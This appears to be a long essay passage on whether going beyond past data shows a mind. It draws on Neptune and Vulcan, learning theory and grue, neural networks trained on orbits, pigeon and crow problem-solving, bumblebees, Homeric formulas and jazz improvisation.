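An almanac of planetary positions is a lookup table. A sailor who wants to know where Jupiter will be on 3 March finds the date and reads off the position. The almanac has no entries for dates after its last page, or for planets that its makers didn't know about. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line. Two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Combined with Newton's laws of motion, it applies to any bodies at any date, including bodies that nobody has seen.

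In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables for Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781. Bouvard couldn't fit a single orbit to both the observations made since then and some older ones by astronomers who had mistaken Uranus for a star, so he discarded the older ones. Within a few years the planet was no longer where his tables predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each assumed that Newton's law of gravitation was correct and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and they calculated where it would have to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, searched where Le Verrier had told him to look and found Neptune within one degree of it.

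Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune's position was partly lucky. He put the planet at about 36 times the earth's distance from the sun, but the true figure is about 30. His orbit was wrong but happened to give nearly the right direction in the 1840s.

Le Verrier reasoned in the same way about Mercury. In 1859 he reported that the point of its orbit nearest the sun was advancing 38 seconds of arc (a second is 1/3,600 of a degree) per century more than the known planets could explain. He proposed an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, between Mercury and the sun. A country doctor named Lescarbault reported seeing a dark spot cross the sun, and Le Verrier believed him. Astronomers looked for this planet, Vulcan, for decades, but it doesn't exist. In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the extra motion, now measured at 43 seconds per century, without a new planet.

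A false prediction counts against a theory, but it can still be a fitting response from the person who made it. Le Verrier's thinking was about as good in 1859, when he proposed Vulcan, as it had been in 1846, when he predicted Neptune, and proposing a planet was a sensible response to what he knew. Anyone judging Le Verrier's mind, rather than Newton's law, should therefore give him nearly as much credit for Vulcan as for Neptune.

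### Grammars as theories

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky described a grammar as a theory of a language. A linguist starts from a *corpus*, a finite collection of sentences that people happen to have produced. The grammar has to project this corpus onto an unlimited set of sentences, just as a physical theory extends a finite number of observations to cases that nobody has observed. Chomsky added that speakers can similarly produce and understand new sentences after hearing a finite and partly accidental sample of a language.

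Chomsky's best-known example is the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which he compared with the same words in reverse order. He assumed that nobody had ever said either, so a list of past sentences could not be used to tell them apart. English speakers recognise the first as grammatical but meaningless and the second as a jumble.

A statistical model of past usage can also tell the two apart, though Chomsky thought that none could. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it rated the first string about 200,000 times as probable as the second. The model grouped words that occur in similar contexts, so it could estimate the probability of word pairs that never appeared in its training text. Chomsky's example therefore shows that speakers have more than a stock of sentences, but not that they have a grammar of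 the kind he proposed.

### Why novel predictions count for more

The Cambridge scholar William Whewell argued in 1840 that a theory has much stronger evidence in its favour when it explains cases "of a kind different" from those its maker had in mind. John Stuart Mill disagreed, arguing that successful predictions mainly impress the uninformed, and that a fact supports a theory equally well whether it was discovered before or after the theory.

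A *novel prediction* is a correct prediction of a kind of fact that the theorist didn't use in building the theory. In *accommodation*, the theorist builds the theory to fit a fact. As Dellsén notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (2025), earlier writers commonly drew the distinction by whether the fact was known before the theory. Mercury's extra motion had been known for 56 years when Einstein explained it, so by the older definition he didn't predict it. But he hadn't adjusted any number in his equations to fit Mercury, so by the newer definition his explanation comes close to a novel prediction. It doesn't fully qualify because he had abandoned an earlier version of the theory partly over its value for this motion, which was too small at 18 arcseconds per century.

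Scientists behave as if the distinction between prediction and accommodation matters. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, describes a scientist who pretends to have predicted results that she had accommodated. It quotes Gardner's view that this is as dishonest as fabricating results. She would gain nothing from the lie if accommodation supported a theory as well as prediction does.

One explanation of what she gains involves *overfitting*, which means fitting a theory to the chance features of a particular set of data. Suppose a student hangs one, two, three and then four equal weights on a spring, and measures stretches of 2.1, 3.9, 6.2 and 7.8 centimetres. The rule "two centimetres per weight" misses every measurement by 0.1 or 0.2. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, can pass through all four points exactly. For six weights, the simple rule predicts 12 centimetres.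 But the cubic predicts 4.1, less than the student measured with three, because it has fitted the measurement errors as well as the spring's behaviour.

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to say how much a closer fit is worth. Under certain assumptions, the best estimate of how well a family of curves will predict new data is

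log-likelihood of its best-fitting curve − k,

where the likelihood is the probability that the curve gives to the data, and k is the number of adjustable numbers. Each extra adjustable number has to make the data at least e ≈ 2.7 times as probable, or it makes the expected predictions worse.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. Outsiders often can't tell whether she has guarded against it, so a successful prediction gives them evidence that she balanced simplicity against fit, since an overfitted theory would probably have failed. If her notebooks show that she took proper care, the prediction adds much less. If two scientists are equally careful, the one who used all the data to build her theory should have the better theory, because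 she had more evidence to work with.

On this account, a novel prediction matters mainly as evidence of how someone arrived at the theory. A judge in the Turing test similarly asks an unexpected question to learn how the respondent arrives at its answers.

### How many examples are enough

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant worked out conditions under which a rule that fits past cases will probably fit new ones. Aaronson recommends the result to anyone interested in how learning from experience can work at all. A learner sees some examples, each with a yes-or-no answer, and looks for a rule that gives all the right answers. The number of examples that is enough is

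m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

- m is the number of examples, which the learner must draw independently and at random.
- H is the set of hypotheses that the learner is willing to consider, and |H| is how many there are. The true rule must be one of them.
- ε is the error rate that the learner will tolerate on future cases.
- δ is the risk the learner will accept that the examples are misleading.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

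If m is this large, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits all the examples will also correctly predict at least a fraction 1 − ε of new cases drawn in the same way.

In the proof, a hypothesis is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis gets each random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. Since (1 − ε)ᵐ is at most e^(−εm), this chance is at most δ once m reaches the value in the formula.

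Suppose the learner accepts an error rate of 1% and a 1% risk of misleading examples, so that ε = δ = 0.01, and considers 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses. That is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, as many as 100 bits can distinguish. Then

m ≥ 100 × ln(2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 0.01) ≈ 100 × (69.3 + 4.6) ≈ 7,400.

Squaring the number of hypotheses, to 2²⁰⁰, raises the requirement only to about 14,300 examples.

The result is very different if the learner is willing to consider any lookup table. With inputs of 100 bits and yes-or-no outputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs and 2^(2¹⁰⁰) possible tables. The formula then gives about 69 × 2¹⁰⁰ examples, which is 69 times the number of inputs. That many examples are enough, but the formula doesn't prove that she needs them all. Fewer examples still won't help her predict the remaining outputs, because for any input she hasn't seen, exactly half of the tables that fit her examples give "yes" and half give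 "no".

Short rules avoid this problem because there are few of them, which the inference from compactness also relied on. Aaronson thinks the theorem comes close to justifying Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, at least if "simpler" means "shorter to write down".

Scientific hypotheses often contain quantities that vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible hypotheses and the formula doesn't apply. A later theorem measures how flexible the hypotheses are instead of counting them. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "yes between a and b, and no elsewhere", but none of them can fit the answers yes, no, yes at three points in a row. Neither theorem provides a method for finding a rule that fits. If the assumptions behind modern cryptography are correct, there are some rules that no efficient method could learn from examples.

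Aaronson sees a more serious drawback in the theorem's requirement that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The theorem describes a student who prepares for an exam by working through last year's questions, rather than an Einstein, whose predictions concerned phenomena unlike any that people had observed. The physicist David Deutsch uses the word "reach" for the power of a good explanation to cover even imaginary situations, such as the sun suddenly disappearing. In 2011, Aaronson described finding a mathematical model of learning that captures this power as an outstanding open problem. The theorem therefore explains how a learner can answer new questions of a familiar kind, but it offers no guarantee about situations that differ in kind from everything the learner has met, including some situations in improvisation.

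### Green and grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a problem for any rule about going beyond the data. In Aaronson's version, a thing is *grue* if it is green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypotheses that emeralds are grue and that they are green equally well. Preferring prediction to accommodation doesn't help, because someone who had adopted the grue hypothesis in 1955 would have been right about every emerald since.

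The obvious objection is that grue is more complicated than green, because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that this depends on the speaker's vocabulary. Let *bleen* mean blue before 2030 and green afterwards. Someone who had grown up with only the words "grue" and "bleen" would define green as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards, so to them green would be the more complicated idea.

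Aaronson replies that changing vocabulary usually lengthens descriptions only by a modest factor, so the choice of vocabulary matters less as learning problems get bigger. This reduces the problem but doesn't settle what colour emeralds will be in 2031. Aaronson grants that it is a real puzzle why green fits the world's regularities and grue doesn't. The sample-size theorem doesn't help either, because it requires examples drawn at random from all the relevant cases, and every emerald examined so far was examined before 2030.

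A learner who goes beyond the data must have a tendency, not contained in the data, to extend them in one way rather than another. Computer scientists call this an *inductive bias*. For example, people expect emeralds to stay green without considering the alternative. A defender of the argument from improvisation can welcome this, since it means that a response to a new case depends on the responder as well as on past inputs. But having an inductive bias is no sign of a mind, because any machine that learns from examples must have one too.

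### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used inductive bias to test whether a neural network that predicts orbits had discovered Newtonian mechanics. They drew a comparison with Johannes Kepler, whose discovery that planets move in ellipses made accurate predictions possible, and Newton, who later explained the ellipses with laws that also apply to many other things.

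Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and between one and ten planets. They then trained a network of the type used in most language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers, to predict where the planets would be next. The network was very accurate on solar systems outside its training data. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

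Next they *fine-tuned* the network, or trained it a little further, on new tasks that should be easy for anyone who knows Newton's laws. In one test they gave it the true gravitational force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. In another they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then summarised its answers using *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a short formula. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The task was possible, because a very simple method that compared cases by their true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

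Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They found something similar in networks trained on records of the board game Othello. When asked to reconstruct the board, these networks often got it wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves, which was all their original training had required. Three language models from 2025 also did poorly when they had to fill in forces along an orbit from ten known values. However, that test was small, its instructions didn't mention that the values were forces, and the models' developers have since released stronger ones.

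Two replies appeared in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. They then tried to read physical quantities from the network's internal activity, scoring each attempt by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

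The results depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100, the researchers could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from the network almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the score for the force rose to 0.999 and the score for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The researchers call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

The Keplerian network predicted ordinary orbits better, so a judge who looked only at those predictions would have preferred it. The researchers deserve some of the credit for the Newtonian network. They chose two positions because Newton's mechanics implies that two are enough. The sun's pull at a given distance was also the same in all their simulated systems, so the network only had to learn how the force depends on the planet's position, which is easier than learning a law that also covers different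 masses.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue instead that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, fitting only a simple linear formula to its internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The same kind of formula applied directly to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so the network must have done much of the computation. Fine-tuning can also suggest knowledge that a network lacks. In a simulated supernova that the networks predicted badly, the simple formula showed almost no correlation, as it should have, but fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71.

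Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation is plausible for the test on our own solar system, which has one star. It is less convincing for the test that produced the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues varied the stars' masses there.

The two findings are compatible, because a network may contain information about forces that a researcher can extract without using that information on a new task itself. Vafa and colleagues had already objected that reading a quantity from a network's activity doesn't show that the network relies on it. For a comparison with minds, use matters more than storage, because an improviser has to draw on what it knows as the situation requires. Still, fine-tuning is a crude way to check for use because it alters the network's connections, whereas an examiner who asks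 a pupil about an unfamiliar planet leaves the pupil's knowledge of physics intact.

A different network did yield Newton's law of gravitation. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) reports that researchers trained it on 30 years of data about the real sun, planets and large moons, then used symbolic regression to find the formula for the force. The method also recovered the bodies' masses. But part of the network was set up to compute forces between bodies, and Vafa and colleagues point out that its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. It had to discover only how the force depends on mass and distance.

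### The theory and the theorist

Newton's law covers planets that Newton never knew about, and it has no mind. Reaching beyond data therefore can't be sufficient for mind.

A defender of the argument could correctly object that a law doesn't respond to anything. Somebody has to notice that Uranus is off course, set up the equations and solve them. Aaronson imagines a person who has never heard of differential equations, which physicists use to calculate motions from forces. That person could apply Newton's theory only by looking up solutions in an enormous table, and would find the theory no more useful than an almanac. But the objection doesn't show that handling new cases is sufficient for having a mind. Computers now use Newton's law to calculate the orbits of newly discovered comets, and nobody credits them with minds for doing so.

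If the credit for predicting Neptune belongs to a theorist, more than one person has a claim to it. Newton found the law of gravitation, but he died in 1727, long before anyone knew of Uranus. Le Verrier and Adams used his law to work out a consequence he had never considered. They also made a choice that the law didn't settle. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they could have concluded that Newton's law fails at great distances, but they kept the law and proposed an undiscovered planet.

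The analogy works better if the theory corresponds to something a person has learned, and the mind to whatever learns, applies and abandons such things. If a teacher gave the pupil her rule for working out 13 × 12, her answer mainly shows how widely the rule applies. It shows that she can find rules only if she found this one herself. Her answer is the same either way, so her examiner needs a different test. He could invent a new game on the spot, show her a few rounds without explaining the rules, and ask her for a good move.

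Even an ability to find rules may not require much of a mind. On Hitchcock and Sober's account, a novel prediction is evidence that the theorist took care not to overfit, but a short program can also guard against overfitting by subtracting one point from a curve's score for each adjustable number. Such a program chooses from a set of curves that its programmer has supplied. Le Verrier similarly looked for an explanation of Mercury's orbit among the possible arrangements of bodies that obey Newton's law, and the right answer wasn't among them. Einstein changed the law, which in Boden's terms makes his creativity transformational and Le Verrier's exploratory. If a machine changed a law of physics, the question of who deserves credit would arise again, as it already has over recent mathematics by machines, because its designers and the people whose work it learned from would also have a claim.

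## Animals and performers who improvise from a repertoire

Everyone who meets a new situation draws on something they already have. Einstein, for example, changed the law of gravitation with the help of geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out sixty years earlier. A *repertoire* is the stock of practised or inherited items that an animal or performer can use, such as a crow's ways of handling sticks or a saxophonist's favourite phrases. Repertoires complicate the argument from improvisation, because a response that looks new may be an old one that the observer has never seen.

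When Descartes proposed his action test, he had no record of what any particular animal had learned. Psychologists can do better by teaching an animal certain skills themselves, then setting it a problem that none of those skills solves alone.

### Pigeons, a box and a banana

In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described six chimpanzees jumping in vain for a banana he had put out of reach. One of them paced about for several minutes, then suddenly moved a crate to within half a metre of the right place, climbed on it and tore the banana down. Köhler took the pause, the sudden start and the smooth performance as signs of *insight*, meaning the animal had grasped the solution instead of finding it by trial and error. But he knew little about what his chimpanzees had done with boxes before.

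Pigeons don't normally push objects to a target or climb on them to reach other things, so an experimenter can teach them both skills from scratch. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, gave their birds three kinds of training:

1. The birds learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which the experimenters moved around the edge of the chamber. Pushing brought no food when the spot was absent.
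2. In separate sessions, with the box fixed in place under a toy banana, the birds learned to climb on the box and peck the banana.
3. The experimenters left each bird with the banana out of reach until it stopped flying and jumping at it.

In the test, the banana hung too high to reach, the box stood away from it, and there was no green spot. The experimenters had never rewarded a bird for pushing the box towards the banana. The first three birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, each began pushing the box towards the banana, correcting its course on the way. When the box was under the banana, the bird stopped pushing, climbed up and pecked the banana. Each bird took less than two minutes.

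Eleven pigeons took part, and the others show which lessons mattered.

| What the birds had learned | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three lessons | 4 | All solved it, three quickly and one after 24 minutes, just under 4 minutes after the experimenters turned down distracting film lights |
| To push towards the spot, climb and peck, but not to give up flying | 1 | Flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 minutes |
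| To climb and peck, and to push the box but not towards anything | 2 | Pushed aimlessly; one solved it after more than 14 minutes |
| To climb and peck, but not to push | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| To peck the banana, but not to climb | 2 | Failed, even with the box already under the banana |

In a letter later that year, *Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving*, Epstein (1984) contrasted his pigeons with a canary in an earlier experiment. The canary had needed 25 rewarded trials before it could move its box smoothly into position, a process Köhler would have called trial and error.

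The pigeons had performed each action before, but none had ever pushed a box to a banana and climbed on it, so the solution wasn't a stored response. In that respect, a pigeon resembles the pupil who finds 13 × 12 by adding two products from her multiplication table.

Epstein and colleagues explained the composition moment by moment, without mentioning insight. At first the banana and the box each prompted the behaviour the bird had learned for it, and the conflict between the two looked like puzzlement. The bird soon stopped reaching for the banana because of its third lesson. It then turned more towards the box, which put it in a situation close to the one in which pushing had brought food. Once it had pushed the box under the banana, it faced the scene from its climbing lessons, so it climbed. Epstein calls this last process *automatic chaining*, because each action creates the situation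 that prompts the next.

The bird had learned to push the box towards a green spot, and Epstein and colleagues admitted that they didn't fully know why it pushed the box towards a banana instead. They suggested that it treated the two alike because both had led to food. As evidence, they reported that birds trained to push ignored the banana until they had also learned to peck it. Luciano later trained two pigeons to push the box *away* from the spot. One of them then pushed it away from the banana, and the other didn't push it at all.

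Epstein went on to combine more skills, teaching climbing and pecking as separate lessons in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* (1985). In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (1987), he put the box behind a door the bird had learned to open, and the bird quickly combined all four skills.

If Epstein's explanation is right, an animal can suddenly solve a new problem without understanding why the solution works. He thought the same processes might explain the behavior of Köhler's chimpanzees and of children. The pigeon results are therefore a reason not to treat the outward signs of insight as proof of understanding in any species.

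### Did the pigeons know what the box was for?

An animal that understands why it is moving a box should care whether it can stand on that box. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tested this by offering pigeons two blue boxes. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and blunt metal points like the spikes that keep pigeons off ledges. The birds had earned the same rewards for pushing each box to a spot.

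Cook and Fowler had first repeated Epstein's experiment with a single box. One of their two birds failed its first test, pushing the box around for twenty minutes and often passing close to the banana. In training, food had arrived the moment the box touched the spot, so the bird may have learned only to push until food came. Cook and Fowler then delayed the food until two seconds after the box reached the spot, and added periods when pushing brought no food. After six of these sessions, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds.

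With two boxes, a bird that had solved the single-box problem pushed both about and never reached the banana. A second bird reached it in all three tests, but in one of them it pushed the useless spiked box much further than the useful flat one. In its first test with two boxes, it pushed the flat box almost six metres, and only about half of its pushes brought the box closer to the banana. When only the flat box was present, it needed 24 seconds and moved the box 45 centimetres, nearly always in the right direction. It could tell the boxes apart, because it later learned within one session to push only the spiked one for food.

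Cook and Fowler conclude that the birds didn't understand the box as a means to an end. The evidence comes from two birds. Neither had practised standing on a blue box, so each had to judge from appearance alone which box would hold it. A bird might know that it needed something to stand on and still judge badly. Even so, Epstein's account explains the aimless pushing more easily, since both boxes had the same history of rewards.

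Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*, turned the problem into a video game, which let them record every move. Pigeons pecked a touchscreen to steer a small figure to a picture of a banana and learned to go round barriers. They separately learned to use portals, which carried the figure across the screen, but only with a green dot as the goal. The tests then combined barriers, portals and the banana. Only three of the eight pigeons reached the tests, after about 92 sessions each.

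On the first such puzzle, all three pigeons took the figure through a portal to the banana, making an average of 2.3 moves in the wrong direction. They began within a second, without the pause that Köhler had noticed. Rodrigues and colleagues call this insight because the solution came as one rapid, ordered sequence, though they explain it much as Epstein did and found no evidence that the birds worked anything out in their heads. In another puzzle, the portals were useless and the figure only had to go round a barrier. One pigeon was slow to abandon the part of its repertoire that didn't help, and sent the figure through the portals eleven times, for about four and a half minutes, before heading for the banana.

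### Betty's hook

Epstein knew what his pigeons had learned because he had taught them, but researchers usually have to guess what wild-caught animals have learned. Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported in 2002 that Betty, a New Caledonian crow at Oxford, had bent straight garden wire into hooks and used them to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. She did this in nine of ten valid trials. New Caledonian crows were already known for making hooked tools from forked twigs, but nobody had seen wild ones bend anything, so Betty seemed to have invented a method for an unfamiliar material.

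The explanation changed when researchers watched more crows. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes 18 wild-caught birds that made 85 hooked tools from plant stems in field aviaries. Ten bent the shafts on purpose. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill, but one wedged its tools into a hole and pulled sideways, as Betty had done with wire. Betty lived in the wild until researchers caught her as a young bird, so she may already have known the technique. Garden wire holds a bend better than a springy stem, so the same vigorous pull would produce a much sharper hook.

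Bayes's rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a crow that understood the problem would bend the wire nine times in ten. If only one in a thousand crows without that understanding would bend it, a bent wire multiplies the odds of understanding by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. But if 10 in 18 would bend it out of habit, the factor falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.6. The true factor is probably somewhat higher, because the wild birds were adding a curve to a shaft that already had a hook, while Betty had to make the hook. The discovery weakened the evidence for Betty's understanding by providing another explanation for her behaviour, though it didn't show what went on in her head.

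Rutz and colleagues accept that Betty may have understood something about the task. In later experiments she learned over several trials to bend strips of aluminium and to unbend strips that were too curved, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit of bending. They also point out that the original experiment lacked a control task in which a straight wire would work. A crow that bent the wire in that task too would probably be following a routine.

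These crows inherit some behaviours and have to learn others. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between*, a review published in December 2025, reports that basic stick use seems to occur throughout the species. Some crows also cut stepped tools from pandanus leaves, but captive adults that had never made these tools didn't start when given the leaves, although they used sticks well. Young crows watch their parents closely and take a year or more to match them. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review from July 2026, likewise finds that the crows' tool use consistently improves with age. An animal's repertoire therefore grows during its life, and two crows of the same species can have different repertoires when they take the same test.

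Rutz and colleagues consider rooks a better case than Betty, because captive rooks have made hooks from wire and nobody has seen wild ones use tools to find food. Other species may have similar abilities that they seldom use. In *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species*, Giri and Garcia-Pelegrin (2025) report that house crows and Sunda crows at Singapore Zoo picked up a hooked stick and used it to get food out of closed containers. This was the first report of tool use in Sunda crows. But as Betty's case shows, an ability that looks new may be one that scientists had not observed before.

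### Bumblebees and a ball

In June 2026, *Science* published a study that gave bumblebees a version of Köhler's problem, with a ball in place of the crate and an artificial flower in place of the banana. According to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, the bees first learned that a blue flower on the floor held a reward and that the ball was movable and harmless. The researchers then moved the flower to the ceiling of a low arena. To reach it, a bee had to roll the ball underneath and climb on top, and many bees did.

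The researchers tried to rule out that the bees were simply steering the ball towards something they could see. Earlier claims about birds had run into this problem. Some birds pull up food on a string, which scientists used to consider insightful, but *Animal Cognition: An End to Insight?* (2013) raises the possibility that the birds just keep doing whatever brings the food visibly closer. In the hardest bee experiment, the flower was in one of two compartments and could not be seen from where the ball started, so the bee had to remember where the flower was and take the ball there.

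Akshaye Bhambore, the lead author, emphasises that nobody had trained the bees to roll the ball. According to the data archive, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), some groups had already moved the ball to get at a reward, so those bees knew that moving it could be useful. Bumblebees also sometimes roll balls without any reward. However, the bees hadn't learned to take the ball to a particular place, which Epstein had spent weeks teaching his pigeons to do. In this respect the bees contributed more of the solution themselves. Olli Loukola, the senior author, says that the team isn't claiming that bees think like humans.

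Bhambore told Scientific American that a few bees ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there. The experimenters couldn't count this as a success, because they had defined success as moving the ball. Bees already know how to hang on to a surface, but these bees put that skill to a fitting use that the test's designers had not foreseen.

### Formulas in oral epic

Human performers can have enormous repertoires. In the late 1920s the American scholar Milman Parry asked why the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* repeat so many phrases. He argued that they came from a tradition of singers who composed as they performed, using *formulas*. A formula is a group of words that singers regularly use in the same metrical position to express a particular idea.

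Homer's line has a strict pattern of long and short syllables. When one character answers another, the line often begins with Greek words meaning "answering him, spoke", and the singer then has seven syllables to fill with the speaker's name. Other beginnings leave five or eight. For each length, the tradition supplied a name and description with the right rhythm:

| Syllables to fill | Odysseus | Achilles |
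|---|---|---|
| 5 | *dios Odysseus* (noble Odysseus) | *dios Achilleus* (noble Achilles) |
| 7 | *polymetis Odysseus* (resourceful Odysseus) | *podas okys Achilleus* (swift-footed Achilles) |
| 8 | *polytlas dios Odysseus* (long-suffering noble Odysseus) | *podarkes dios Achilleus* (swift-footed noble Achilles) |

This explains why Achilles is "swift-footed" even when he is giving a speech in his hut. The singer used the epithet because he needed seven syllables, not because it suited the scene.

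Parry could not observe Homer performing, so from 1933 he recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia with his assistant Albert Lord, who published the results in *The Singer of Tales* (1960). The singers produced between ten and twenty lines a minute, each of ten syllables, sometimes for hours. Lord took a 15-line passage by one singer and searched about 12,000 lines by the same man for repetitions. About a quarter of the whole lines and half of the half-lines occurred elsewhere word for word. The rest followed familiar patterns with different words.

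When Lord compared recordings of the same song, the words differed, even though some of the singers claimed to repeat a song word for word. In a test, Parry had a singer perform a song of 2,294 lines in front of Avdo Međedović, an illiterate butcher who had never heard it, and then asked Međedović without warning to sing it. His version told the same story in 6,313 lines, with added descriptions, speeches and feelings.

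Avdo could not have had this version ready, since he had only just heard the story. But most of his phrases would have been familiar to any singer in the region, so he did not invent his language on the spot. ELIZA also filled in templates, but it did not track what a conversation was about. Avdo had to keep a plot consistent for thousands of lines, and singers like him also lengthened or shortened a song depending on how long the audience would listen. Most of the composing was therefore done at a larger scale than the phrase.

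### Charlie Parker's phrases

Similar research on jazz has concentrated on the saxophonist Charlie Parker. In his 1974 dissertation, the musicologist Thomas Owens catalogued roughly a hundred short figures that recur in Parker's recorded solos. In *The Creative Action Theory of Creativity*, Carruthers cites Owens's later work for the finding that Parker built his solos mostly by arranging and rearranging such fragments, which ranged from two or three notes to about a dozen.

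In *How Jazz Musicians Improvise* (2014), Martin Norgaard used a computer to find repeated patterns in 48 of Charlie Parker's solos. He converted the solos into *intervals*, the distances in pitch between successive notes, so that a pattern would match even when it started on a different note. Of all the notes, 82.6% began a pattern of four intervals (five notes) that occurred more than once, and 57.6% began one that also repeated its rhythm. On average, the pattern starting at a given note occurred about 26 times in the solos. The longest repeated pattern had 49 intervals.

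The first of these numbers isn't enough to show that Parker retrieved phrases from memory, because chance can also produce a high rate of repetition. Suppose a player with no stored phrases chose each interval at random from eight possibilities. There would be 8⁴ = 4,096 possible patterns of four intervals. In 10,000 notes, a given pattern would turn up about 2.4 times on average, and about 91% of the notes would begin a pattern that also occurs somewhere else. The average of 26 is harder to get by chance, though a player who favoured small steps would repeat himself more often than this random one. The repetition of a 49-interval pattern can't be chance, since there are more than 10⁴⁴ possible patterns of that length.

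The psychologist and jazz pianist Philip Johnson-Laird rejects the idea that improvisers mainly string together phrases they have learned. In a 2002 paper also called *How Jazz Musicians Improvise*, he argues that they know a tune's chord sequence by heart and generate the melody from rules they can't put into words. He points out that somebody had to make up the phrases, so retrieval can't fully explain improvisation. He also thinks it is easier to make up a melody that fits the next chord than to search a large memory for one. The rules must be simple enough to use without storing intermediate results, because players have no time to revise. Johnson-Laird wrote a program that improvised bass lines in this way.

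His view and Norgaard's are hard to tell apart, as a small example shows. Suppose a player's only rule is to start on one of the three notes of the current chord, then take three steps up or down the scale. The rule allows 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 figures. If he plays one figure per bar, he must have repeated at least one after 25 bars, even if he has never memorised any. A listener who wrote down the figures would report that he has a stock of 24 phrases.

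Norgaard argues that stored sequences of sounds and movements better explain so many patterns with their rhythms attached. That is plausible for Parker, who practised obsessively, but it doesn't refute Johnson-Laird's point about where the phrases came from. Both explanations can also be true of the same player at different times, since a figure he first works out from the rules may become a habit within weeks. Norgaard allows that players store patterns without meaning to. Neither explanation supports the idea that Parker's solos existed before he played them. If he had only a hundred figures and joined eight of them, he could choose from 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ sequences. At one second per figure, it would take about 2.5 billion years to play them all.

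### Ryle on ordinary thinking

Gilbert Ryle, who had distinguished skill from habit, thought that jazz musicians and epic singers differ only in degree from anybody who is paying attention. His essay *Improvisation* (1976) observes that most of what happens is to some extent unprecedented and will never happen again. Someone who is thinking about what he is doing therefore has to adjust to the situation by applying lessons he has already learned. Ryle calls the result "a union of some Ad Hockery with some know-how".

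A driver meets a cow on a narrow bend at dusk, with a van behind her. She has braked and steered thousands of times, but never in this exact situation. She needs those practised skills to avoid flailing, but she also has to think about how to use them instead of just doing what she always does at that bend. On Ryle's account, a repertoire is therefore part of improvising. Asma (2017), in *The Evolution of Imagination*, agrees that improvisers draw on what they already know and on whatever is around them, and adds that completely unrestricted improvisation would be more like noise.

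One difficulty for Ryle is that every situation is new in some respect. This afternoon's exact sequence of temperatures is new to a thermostat, but nobody would say that the thermostat improvises. Ryle has to answer that a thinker adjusts to the differences that matter and watches for mistakes, which is why he says that she improvises *warily*. The driver slows down because the cow might move, whereas a thermostat responds only to temperature. Block's conversation machine makes no adjustments of its own, because its programmers made them all in advance.

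### Acting before thinking

Peter Carruthers argues that a person can do something creative without first having a creative thought. People often assume that an improviser has a new idea and then carries it out, but he thinks the order is sometimes reversed, and he offers three reasons.

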